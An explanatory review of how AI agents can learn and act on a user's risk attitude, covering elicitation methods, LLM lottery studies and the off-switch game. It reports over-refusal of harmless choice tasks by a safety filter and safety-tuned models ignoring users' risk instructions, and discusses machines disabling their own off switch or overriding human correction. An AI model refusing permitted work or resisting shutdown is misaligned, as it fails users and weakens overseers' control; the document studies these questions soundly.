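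An easier way for a person to reveal their risk attitude is to react to a single proposal. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) describes an automated investment adviser that estimates a client's risk aversion, γ, proposes the best investment for that estimate, and asks the client to score it. Wang and Wong assume the utility function u(x) = −exp(−γx), under which a client with twice the γ wants half as much money in the stock. They treat the score as the probability that the client accepts the proposal. It is 100% when the estimate is right and falls steadily as the estimate moves away in either direction. Each lower score therefore fits two values of γ, so the client also says whether the proposal was too cautious or too aggressive. If the score is exact, one round is enough to identify γ.

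If the scores are noisy, the adviser can average the values of γ that they imply, and the typical error after N scores is then proportional to 1/√N. In one simulated run, an adviser that used only the latest feedback made proposals that scored anywhere from 43% to 99%, while one that averaged reached 99.7% by the ninth proposal. PreFER always proposes its best guess instead of choosing the most informative question, so the client gets reasonable advice along the way, though learning may be slower.

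Averaging works only if the errors cancel out. Bad news that makes a client call every proposal too aggressive would push all the estimates in the same direction. A client may also disagree with the adviser's forecast. In Wang and Wong's simulated market, a stock gains 15% with 70% probability and otherwise loses 10%. A client with γ = 5 who privately puts the chance of a gain at 60% wants the same investment as a client with γ = 7.7 who believes the forecast. If the first client later accepts the forecast, the adviser's proposals will be too cautious. Wang and Wong tested the method only on simulated clients, and they note that a single score may not identify a client's attitude if describing the client's preferences takes more than one parameter.

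### Telling the explanations apart

A few well-chosen questions can separate several causes of caution. Suppose four users all refuse the running gamble. The first has logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, the second has λ = 2.25, the third has the risk function r(p) = p², and the fourth is risk-neutral but wrongly believes that the chance of success is only 40%. The assistant could ask each user whether they would accept the gamble with 80 added to every outcome, with the stakes divided by ten, or from the other side, which gains 80 if the action fails and loses 100 if it succeeds.

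| Reason for refusing | 80 added to every outcome | Stakes divided by ten | Other side of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Loss aversion | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Risk weighting | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pessimistic belief | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

Each user gives a different pattern of answers. Without the last question, the assistant could not distinguish the risk-weighting user from the pessimist, because giving a 60% chance a weight of 0.36 has the same effect on this gamble as believing the chance is 36%.

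Real users will be harder to classify. Someone who thinks of the extra 80 as already theirs will still see a loss, and their loss aversion will look like risk weighting. Many people also dislike unknown odds in themselves. In the Ellsberg paradox, which Singh and colleagues describe, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Such a person may refuse both sides of a bet on the assistant's action. To test whether the unknown odds are the reason, the assistant could offer the same prizes on a draw from an urn with 60 winning balls out of 100.

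Noise is especially a problem for the small-stakes question. With β = 0.05, the loss-averse user accepts the reduced gamble about 49% of the time, and the user with curved utility accepts it about 53% of the time. If the noise stayed the same at lower stakes, it would take more than a thousand answers to tell the two users apart with confidence.

The assistant can distinguish noise from caution by varying the prize. If the possible loss stays at 80, a user with λ = 1 accepts half the time when the prize is about 53, and a user with λ = 2.25 accepts half the time when it is 120. Noise changes how sharply the acceptance rate rises around that prize, but not the prize at which the user accepts half the time.

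Noise can be measured in choices with no uncertainty, but the estimate would be too low for gambles. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) shows that a curved utility function has no effect on such choices, so any mistakes must come from something else. But the softmax formula with β = 0.05 predicts that a user offered a sure 28 will turn it down 20% of the time, which is absurd, so people evidently make more errors when they have to weigh probabilities.

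Lazzati and Metelli also studied how much data a learner needs if the person maximizes expected utility and the learner knows the reward. Choices in one environment usually fit many utility functions, which can predict different behaviour in other environments. Only one utility function fits a complete record of the best choices in every possible environment. Nobody will ever have such a record, but the result implies that choices from varied environments are more informative than repeated choices from the same one.

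The researchers also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at different points in a small game. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. Either curved utility or a reference point that moves as winnings build up could explain this. In both cases, a learner that ignores past winnings would misjudge the risk attitudes of most of this group.

### What no choice can reveal

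Even a perfect record of a person's choices cannot show whether their caution is a preference or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all their biases. A machine observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

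The user who refuses the running gamble may mind losses 2.25 times as much as gains and choose sensibly, or may mind both equally but have a bias that makes them choose as if λ were 2.25. The user could even want to lose money and always pick the option that is worst by their own standards. All three accounts predict the same choice for every gamble. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such preferences "prediction-identical" and points out that no evidence can change their relative probability. An assistant that initially considers preference and bias equally likely will still do so after a thousand refusals.

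Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help for the machine to choose the simplest account of a person's behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and some absurd ones contain almost nothing else, such as the account that people want exactly whatever they do. A realistic account has to describe both desires and biases, so it is probably longer. Reversing it, so that the person wants the opposite and plans badly, adds hardly any length. Program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable.

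They conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree on them. For example, a designer can reasonably assume that the user does not want to lose money. Loss aversion is a harder case because informed people disagree about whether it is a mistake.

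The assistant could ask the user why they are cautious, in conversation or through written instructions. An answer is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies, but interpreting it requires only the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say about their reasons. If the answer doesn't settle whether the caution is an error, the assistant still has to decide how to act on it.

### Wrong models and changing attitudes

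Small errors in these assumptions may matter a great deal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then found that even a very slight error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

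An assistant can easily mistake noise in a user's choices for loss aversion. A risk-neutral user with β = 0.01 accepts the running gamble about 57% of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 0.05 would infer from this rate that λ is about 1.7.

Skalse and Abate's result concerns the worst-case error, not the typical one. Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that even a rough estimate of λ is useful, provided that loss aversion is what actually makes the user cautious.

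Even a good estimate of a person's risk attitude goes out of date. Wang and colleagues assume that each investor's attitude stays the same throughout the simulated market, while Wang and Wong let clients start a new round of scoring when their preferences change. A Bayesian assistant can instead lower its confidence over time. If it assumes a 10% chance each month that the user's attitude has been redrawn at the original equal odds, its 91% confidence in λ = 2.25 falls to 87% after one month and 62% after a year without new choices.

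The assistant should lose confidence in the same way when it moves from one kind of decision to another. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion, so an assistant that is 91% sure of a user's λ from their stock trades has little reason to be as sure when the same user asks about surgery.

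## How well do present AI agents act on the risk attitude of the person they serve?

The methods described so far keep explicit probabilities over λ or γ. Many of today's AI agents are instead built on language models, which infer what a user would choose from the user's plain-language description of what they want or from a record of their past decisions. Two studies from autumn 2026 give direct evidence of how well this works for risk. One measured how accurately an agent predicts the choices of particular people, and the other measured how models choose for a person they know nothing about.

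### Predicting one person's choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang had 267 US adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With these choices in view, each person then had to spend at least a minute writing instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, everyone chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that these choices would be used to score the agents. One randomly drawn decision, possibly an agent's, paid real money, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

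For each person, Ellis and Huang set up one agent that saw the 13 earlier choices and another that saw only the instructions. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They scored each agent by its match rate, the share of the 13 new choices it predicted correctly.

| Information available | Match rate | Correct out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% | 8.8 |
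| The person's written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |
| All 13 earlier choices, with a standard economic model in place of the agent | 75% | 9.8 |

The economic model in the last row is expected utility with a single risk parameter, γ, and random error. Its score is not statistically different from that of the agent that saw the same choices.

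The gains over 65% are small. Compared with having no information, knowing 13 of a person's choices gave the agent about one more correct prediction out of 13, and the written instructions gave it less than one more. The agent did fairly well without information partly because two of the 13 questions were easy, with one lottery either better in every respect or much better on average. An agent that saw the person's choices got 99% of the easy questions right. It got about 70% right on the other 11, where people's attitudes to risk matter more, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

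It's unclear how much of the remaining 30% any agent could predict. Tversky and Kahneman found that people were inconsistent when asked for the same certainty equivalents twice, and even a perfect model of someone's attitude would miss the choices they make at random. Prospect theory, which has more parameters, did about as well as the one-parameter model and Claude. This suggests that 13 choices don't contain much more usable information than Claude extracted, although all three methods could be missing the same information.

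Two past choices could be as useful as the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from questions like Allais's. Two choices on easy questions were less useful, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

The instructions people wrote averaged 239 characters and often used words such as "highest" and "chance". The instructions Claude wrote averaged 1,546 characters and referred far more often to expected value. Claude's also predicted the choices better, so a written description can carry most of the information in the choices, but people find it hard to write one. For example, an instruction to be careful about losses leaves out the number that the agent needs. It fits both a user with λ = 1.5, for whom the running gamble is worth 12, and a user with λ = 2.25, for whom it is worth −12.

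Past choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of people, instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people who often showed Allais-type patterns. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. Among people who showed no such patterns, the two did not differ significantly. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from expected utility have more to explain, since they have to describe how they treat probabilities as well as how they value money.

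Users may not reliably pick the method that suits them. When Ellis and Huang asked subjects to choose an agent, only 56% of those for whom one agent was better picked that agent, which is not significantly more than half. Most subjects chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

### When instructions and choices disagree

The two agents made different predictions on 25% of questions. When Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both kinds of information, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases. In a repeat of the study with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figure was 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the two companies train their models. That is possible, but the models also differ in many other ways.

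The match rates imply that Claude tended to follow the instructions, which were a slightly worse guide than the choices. Each question had two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever the two disagreed, which happened on a quarter of the questions. The choice-based agent was three points ahead over all questions, so it must have been right in about 56% of the disagreements, since 0.25 × (0.56 − 0.44) = 0.03. Following the instructions in two-thirds of the disagreements would make Claude right in only about 48% of them, unless it was good at telling when the instructions were right.

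This is a fault only if people's later choices are the right standard. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish people's stated preferences from those their behaviour reveals, and point out that some users may want an agent to do better than they would. A user who knows they gamble too much might write cautious instructions for that reason. An agent that obeyed them would count as mistaken under the match rate.

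### Telling a model which attitude to adopt

*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models with the kind of questionnaires that financial advisers give clients. The models' risk scores changed with the risk tolerance that the prompt assigned. When the prompt assigned none, GPT scored as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative, so two users who don't state their risk attitude could get different treatment from different models.

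The models also gave higher risk scores to younger and wealthier investors, and much lower scores to people who had never invested. These are reasonable guesses about groups, but an agent that relies on them will take too much risk for a cautious 25-year-old. An agent may serve unusual users poorly even if they describe themselves to it. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on models that shop for people, reports that models can be inconsistent in following an assigned character, especially if it has uncommon preferences.

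A model may also apply an attitude to risk where it should make no difference. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. Without an instruction about risk, models bid 2.67 too low on average, and an instruction to be risk-averse increased this to 4.71. Claude bid 8.40 too high when told to be risk-seeking. A cautious person who told a model to be risk-averse would lose auctions they should have won, without reducing their risk.

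Most of these tests stated the odds in the prompt, but in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) agents had to learn them from experience. Agents built on Llama-3.3-70B foraged at nine locations with known rewards, where larger rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. The study used eight prompts that ranged from cautious to bold, and agents took steadily more risk as the prompts became bolder. This suggests that an assigned attitude can affect behaviour over many steps. However, the prompts described invented characters, so the study doesn't show that agents can match a real person's degree of caution.

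### Choosing for a person the model knows nothing about

Mikaelson and colleagues studied what models assume about people when the prompt describes no one in particular. Nine models chose between various sure amounts and the token gamble described earlier, an even chance of 20 or nothing. To find each certainty equivalent, they fitted a curve to the model's answers and took the sure amount at which the model would choose the gamble half the time.

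A measured value of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral, presumably because the sure amounts rose in steps of one token. A risk-neutral model chooses the gamble over a sure 9 and is indifferent at 10, so if it takes the sure amount in a tie, its curve crosses the halfway point between 9 and 10.

In one version, the model chose for itself. In the others, it estimated what a human or another AI system would prefer, then chose on their behalf.

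| Model (developer) | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
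| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models (Opus 5, Gemini, Llama, Kimi and GLM) distinguished between recipients, and all five were more cautious for a human than for themselves. Llama was risk-seeking for itself, so its added caution made it only roughly risk-neutral for a human. GPT-5.6 stayed at 9.50 for every recipient, even when told that each token was worth $10 to the person. Stating this value made Gemini more cautious by a further 0.67 tokens, and Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek more cautious by smaller amounts.

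Most people are not risk neutral. In the survey by Chapman and colleagues, only 39% of US adults preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, so the typical adult's certainty equivalent was no more than about 79% of the gamble's expected value. For a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens, that would be 7.9 tokens or less. If attitudes to dollars carry over to tokens, Opus 5 and Kimi were close to the typical person, while GPT-5.6 and the other risk-neutral models were too willing to take risks. But a model that treated everyone as typical would serve the 39% who preferred the gamble poorly.

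All the tokens were gains, so the experiment can't show whether a model allows for loss aversion. It also used only even odds. Even Kimi, the most cautious of the nine models on a person's behalf, would probably accept the running gamble, which a user with λ = 2.25 would want the agent to refuse. Kimi's certainty equivalent of 7.76 corresponds to a weight of 0.39 on a 50% chance in Buchak's formula. If its weights follow a power of the probability, as r(p) = p² does, a 60% chance gets a weight of about 0.50, and the running gamble is worth about 10.

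### Larger stakes

The same study tested whether the models' caution depends on the size of the bet. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini would give up about 5% of the expected value for certainty at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. The share rose from 10% to 24% for Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6. Llama and Qwen stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every size.

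More caution at higher stakes is reasonable for most people. Someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would give up practically nothing at $10 and about 13% at $10 million. But the right amount of caution depends on the person's wealth, which the prompts didn't mention. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating people in their training data, or that safety training may have made them careful when more is at stake. Either way, someone who tests an agent on a small investment account could find it more cautious than expected when they hand over their savings.

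### Why newer models are closer to risk-neutral

Models have moved quickly towards risk neutrality. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was clearly risk-averse in the 20-token gamble, but the later GPT-5.1 had a certainty equivalent of 9.29, close to the neutral 9.5. Newer models also answer more consistently when a question is repeated or reworded in ways that shouldn't matter.

Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends have the same cause, which is that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and choose the highest. That calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. The behaviour of older models supports this explanation, since they were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt made the calculation easier, for example by asking them to reason before answering.

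Older models could usually do the arithmetic, however. In written explanations for choices with the lower expected value, most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of cases and rarely got it wrong. The older ones more often let the circumstances outweigh expected value. Among explanations for choices that did maximize expected value, the share that ignored the circumstances altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence is only suggestive, because two other language models classified the explanations and a model's explanation may not reflect how it really decided.

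This trend is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to act on their risk attitude, because a user's caution should sometimes outweigh the expected value. GPT-5.6 might still follow a clear instruction to be cautious, since the experiment tested only what it does without one. But a user who doesn't think to give that instruction would get a risk-neutral agent.

Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while the other models were almost always neutral. In one scenario, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a guaranteed return of 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. In one answer to a version of this scenario, Opus 5 noted that the risky fund had the higher average return but chose the safe fund, because the pensions are fixed promises and a shortfall would hurt retired people who had not agreed to the risk. This is closer than risk neutrality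 to what a thoughtful human adviser would do. GPT-5.6 and Gemini were also cautious in this scenario.

Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four leading models tested for stability. (It has the highest score in the paper's table, where lower numbers mean more stability, although one sentence in the paper contradicts this ranking.) Its certainty equivalent moved by as much as 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, which is more than the 1.12-token difference between its choices for itself and for a human. The comparison between recipients used the same format throughout, so that difference is probably real, but 7.98 is not a fixed measure of how cautiously Opus 5 chooses for people.

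### Refusals and safety training

Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it had so many refusals. A safety filter produced these without giving a reason. They occurred every time the model was supposed to choose tokens for itself and 69% of the time when it was choosing for a human. Opus 5 had no refusals in 17,750 attempts. The wording of the prompt seems to have mattered more than the decision itself. In a scenario about how much independence an AI system should have, the refusal rate was 89% when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first.

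An agent's refusal to choose can seem cautious without serving a cautious user. In the running gamble, refusing has the same result as turning the gamble down, since the user neither gains nor loses anything. But when the choice is between a sure 8 tokens and a gamble, refusing leaves the user with neither.

Some earlier evidence suggests that safety training can make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, trained five models on a small set of harmless, helpful and honest answers, then measured how the models' choices changed in several standard tests of risk attitude. A 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its willingness to take risks.

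The largest change was in Mistral-7B, a small model with little previous safety training. In one test, it had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the amount bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. The average gain is about 16 cents per dollar bet, so a risk-neutral investor would bet all $10. Mistral bet $5.65 on average before the extra training and $1.05 afterwards.

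The training also made Mistral less responsive to instructions. When prompted to be risk-loving, the original model bet $8.16 and the retrained one bet nothing. But the version trained only on harmlessness responded more strongly than the original, betting $9.00 under the same instruction and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse. Safety training evidently need not make a model ignore its user's attitude to risk.

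These results may be a poor guide to current models. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, barely changed, probably because it already scored above 90% on the ethical questions. Retraining a small model on fewer than 200 examples can also have side effects. Mistral's accuracy on questions about sentiment, for instance, fell from 70% to 17%. A comparison with a model trained on the same amount of unrelated text would help show how much of the caution came from the ethical content. Across a wider range of models, Ouyang and colleagues found that safer models tended to be more cautious, but in the two tests for which they give figures, safety rankings explained only 8% to 9% of the variation in risk attitudes.

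Mikaelson and colleagues found that most developers' newer models are closer to risk-neutral than their predecessors. Safety training is still standard, so this trend also counts against a simple link between safety training and caution. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 fit such a link better, but we don't know which part of Anthropic's training made them cautious.

### Which information should an agent use?

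An agent can act on a user's attitude to risk only if it has good information about it. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare several sources of this information on whether they really measure that attitude and give consistent results. Their verdicts favour observed behaviour where good records exist, then people's general descriptions of themselves, then hypothetical lotteries, though they don't formally rank the sources.

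Observed behaviour is useful because it can include decisions of the same kind the agent will make, such as a user's past trades for an investment agent. The main danger is inferring too much from these decisions. A user who bought one stock instead of another may never have looked at the other one. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the agent also ask how satisfied the user was with a trade.

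Self-reports about particular events are less reliable, because people forget details and tend to present themselves favourably. But in a survey of about 22,000 Germans, a general question about how willing people were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall attitude. Self-reports in the survey also predicted behaviour in experiments with real money.

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical lotteries. In experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people were more cautious when the winnings were real, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only in that case. Different kinds of lottery questions can also give conflicting results about which of two people is more risk-averse.

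The German survey seems to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion that there is no general trait of risk aversion. In the survey, a single factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes to risk across areas such as driving, health and money. The conflict may partly be because people answered all these questions about themselves in one survey and may have tried to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman compared caution about gains with caution about losses, in only 25 students. Even on the survey's figures, a substantial part of a person's attitude is specific to one area of life.

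Ellis and Huang found that lottery choices were more informative than people's own descriptions, which also seems to contradict the order above. But they used the choices to predict more lottery choices, with real money at stake, and asked for free-form instructions instead of a rating on a scale. Their result fits another recommendation by Clatterbuck and colleagues, to learn people's preferences from decisions that closely resemble the ones the agent will make.

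Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using a rating from 0 to 10 to assign each new user to one of five broad classes of risk attitude. An agent might plan for a user of average caution to reach the airport three hours before an international flight. It would allow six hours for an extremely cautious user and one for an extreme risk-lover. It would then adjust its travel planning to the user's behaviour, without applying what it learned to other areas. The proposal still needs testing, but Ellis and Huang found that a model with a single risk parameter predicted people's choices as well as Claude did, which gives some reason to think that a coarse measure can be enough.

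### From lotteries to real tasks

Lottery studies leave out much of what an agent has to do. Their prompts state the odds and prizes and make the gamble obvious. In the earlier flight example, nobody would tell the agent that the user had a 60% chance of making the connection. The agent would have to notice the risk, estimate it, and remember while comparing fares that this user dislikes gambles.

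Agents can still take a user's circumstances into account after a long task, at least when they write their conclusions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, 2026) gave agents pairs of research tasks that differed in one fact about the user, such as whether a backpacker was male or female. They scored how far the agents' work differed in the expected direction, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a full difference. Final recommendations scored 0.83 on average, but searches scored only 0.15.

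The two scores use slightly different scales, and only 63% of the pairs had final reports clear enough to compare. If agents treat risk attitude the same way, though, an agent might recommend the safer flight to a cautious user without looking up how often passengers miss the connection. Its advice would suit the user's attitude but rely on a guess about the odds.

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models' answers to lottery questions may not predict what they do as agents. They cite research in which models' stated preferences were only weakly related to their behaviour in tasks, and they note that models can often detect artificial tests. They leave to future work whether their risk profiles predict behaviour in real tasks. A good test would use people whose attitudes to risk are already known from their own travel or investment decisions. Agents would book trips or manage accounts for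 them without being told the odds, and researchers could check whether the cautious people's agents took fewer risks and whether each person approved of the result.

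## Why does uncertainty about a person's risk attitude give a machine a reason to defer?

An agent that guesses its user's attitude to risk will sometimes guess wrong. It can avoid acting on a wrong guess by deferring to the user, but this takes up the user's time, so a designer needs to know when deferring is worthwhile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) answers this for a machine that is unsure what a person wants, and the answer also applies to a machine that is unsure how much risk the person accepts.

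### The off-switch game

The game has one robot and one human, and the robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's move | Human would approve | Human would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | U | U |
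| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot tries to get the human as much value as possible, but it has only a probability distribution over U. The human knows U and approves the action whenever U is at least 0.

Under these conditions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that proposing is never worse on average than acting or switching off. The proof takes a few lines. If U is positive, the human approves and the proposal yields U. If U is negative, the human refuses and the proposal yields 0. Proposing therefore yields the larger of U and 0 in every case, while acting always yields U and switching off always yields 0. What holds in every case also holds on average, so

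E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Proposing beats acting by the average loss that the human's refusals prevent, and it beats switching off by the average gain that the human's approvals allow. If the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, both amounts are positive, so proposing is strictly the best move.

Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, illustrates the theorem with an assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Neth (2025) works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40% of cases in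 which Alice refuses a hotel that would have been worth −20 to her on average.

Asking still helps when Rob is already confident, but much less. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

The advantage also depends on Alice's refusals reflecting what she wants. If she refused half of all proposals at random, asking about the first hotel would be worth 5, half as much as booking it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that kind of refusal to a lightning strike that happens to disable the robot.

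### The value of information

The theorem closely resembles one that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence, and Good answered that someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

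Someone who decides now has to pick a single option for every possible state of the world, while someone who observes first can pick the best option for each result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize national income and can set either one tax regime for the whole country or a separate one for each state. Separate regimes can't do worse, because the government could always choose the same one everywhere. They do no better if the same regime is best in every state, just as an observation is worthless if it could not change the decision.

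A user's approval or refusal is an observation of this kind, since it tells the machine whether U is positive. But Neth points out that deferring is not quite the same as learning. Good's decision-maker keeps all the original options after the observation, while a machine that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal. This doesn't matter in the off-switch game, because the human always makes the decision the machine would have made if it had known U. It does matter if the human can be wrong, which is the subject of the next section.

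### Adding the risk attitude

The theorem does not depend on why U is uncertain. In the hotel example, Rob doesn't know how much Alice likes hotels. In the running gamble, U is the value the user gives to the whole gamble, and it is uncertain because the assistant knows the amounts and the odds but not the user's λ. The calculation that follows is a simple application of the theorem, not a published result. Published work on assisting cautious people can take a different approach. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), for instance, treats a human's risk aversion as a bias that the robot should eliminate.

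Let p be the probability, earlier called q, that the user has λ = 2.25 and values the gamble at −12. Otherwise the user has λ = 1 and values it at 28. Then

- acting is worth 28 − 40p, as before,
- deferring is worth 28(1 − p), because only the user with λ = 1 approves,
- doing nothing is worth 0.

The gain from asking is the difference in value between deferring and the better of the other two options. It equals 12p or 28(1 − p), whichever is smaller.

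| p | Acting | Deferring | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 25.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | −8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The gain from asking peaks at 8.4, when p is 0.7 and the assistant would otherwise be indifferent between acting and doing nothing. For a single gamble, asking is never worthwhile if it costs more than 8.4. If it costs 3, the assistant should act when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and about 0.89, and do nothing when p is higher.

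If the assistant couldn't ask, only the average of the gamble's possible values would matter, so an assistant with p = 0.5 would behave exactly like one that knew the gamble was worth 8. The option to ask makes the spread of those values matter too.

The same is true if λ can take many values. Suppose λ follows a bell curve around 1.955, the mean in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues. The gamble is then worth −2.6 on average, so an assistant that can't ask should decline it. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in λ, asking is worth about 5.2, because many users would want the gamble. With a standard deviation of 0.1, asking is worth only about 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, for bell curves in general, the incentive to ask grows with the spread of the gamble's value and shrinks as its average moves away from zero.

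Another advantage of deferring is that the assistant doesn't need to know why the user is cautious. Telling loss aversion from risk weighting or a curved utility function takes several carefully chosen questions, but a refusal protects the user from the gamble in the running example whichever explanation is right.

### The cost of a fixed assumption

A designer who assumes risk neutrality sets p to 0. The machine then values both acting and asking at 28, so if asking carries any penalty, it acts. A user with λ = 2.25 gets a gamble they value at −12 and would have refused.

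Setting p to 1 causes the opposite problem. The machine values the gamble at −12 and asking at 0, the same as doing nothing, so it has no reason to propose the gamble. A user with λ = 1 then misses a gamble worth 28 to them and may never find out.

The second mistake can easily be the worse one. If half of all users have λ = 2.25, a machine that always acts leaves its users 6 worse off on average than free asking would, and one that never proposes the gamble leaves them 14 worse off. A designer worried about reckless machines therefore can't assume that treating every user as cautious is harmless.

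A machine can make the same mistake without starting out certain. Suppose its evidence supports p = 0.3, but it passes only the most likely value, λ = 1, to the part of the program that makes decisions. Asking is worth 3.6, but the program calculates its value as zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) warns more generally that an AI system whose learning method ignores uncertainty may disable its own off switch.

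Even a machine that tracks its uncertainty can be too confident for a human to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, a block on the side is the only good move for the human's shape, but it is also one of two good moves for the other shape. A robot that assumes the human is choosing moves as if working alone treats a side block as only two-to-one evidence for the human's shape. If the robot initially gave the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, no move the human can make at that point will stop it from building that shape.

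An assistant that only watches its user's choices can have the same problem. If it starts with p = 0.1 and sees the user refuse a similar gamble elsewhere, the softmax formula with β = 0.05 raises p to only about 0.27. It still calculates that acting is worth about 17, so it would go ahead without asking. If it had proposed the gamble to the user, a single refusal would have stopped it, however little the refusal changed its estimate of λ.

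Critics of the off-switch game object that its guarantee depends too heavily on the machine's starting beliefs. *New paper*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes a reply by the researcher Ryan Carey, who would prefer systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified component works, even if their beliefs about what people want are wrong. The objection also applies to risk attitudes, because the calculation above does not include a check for whether the designer has given the assistant a badly mistaken p.

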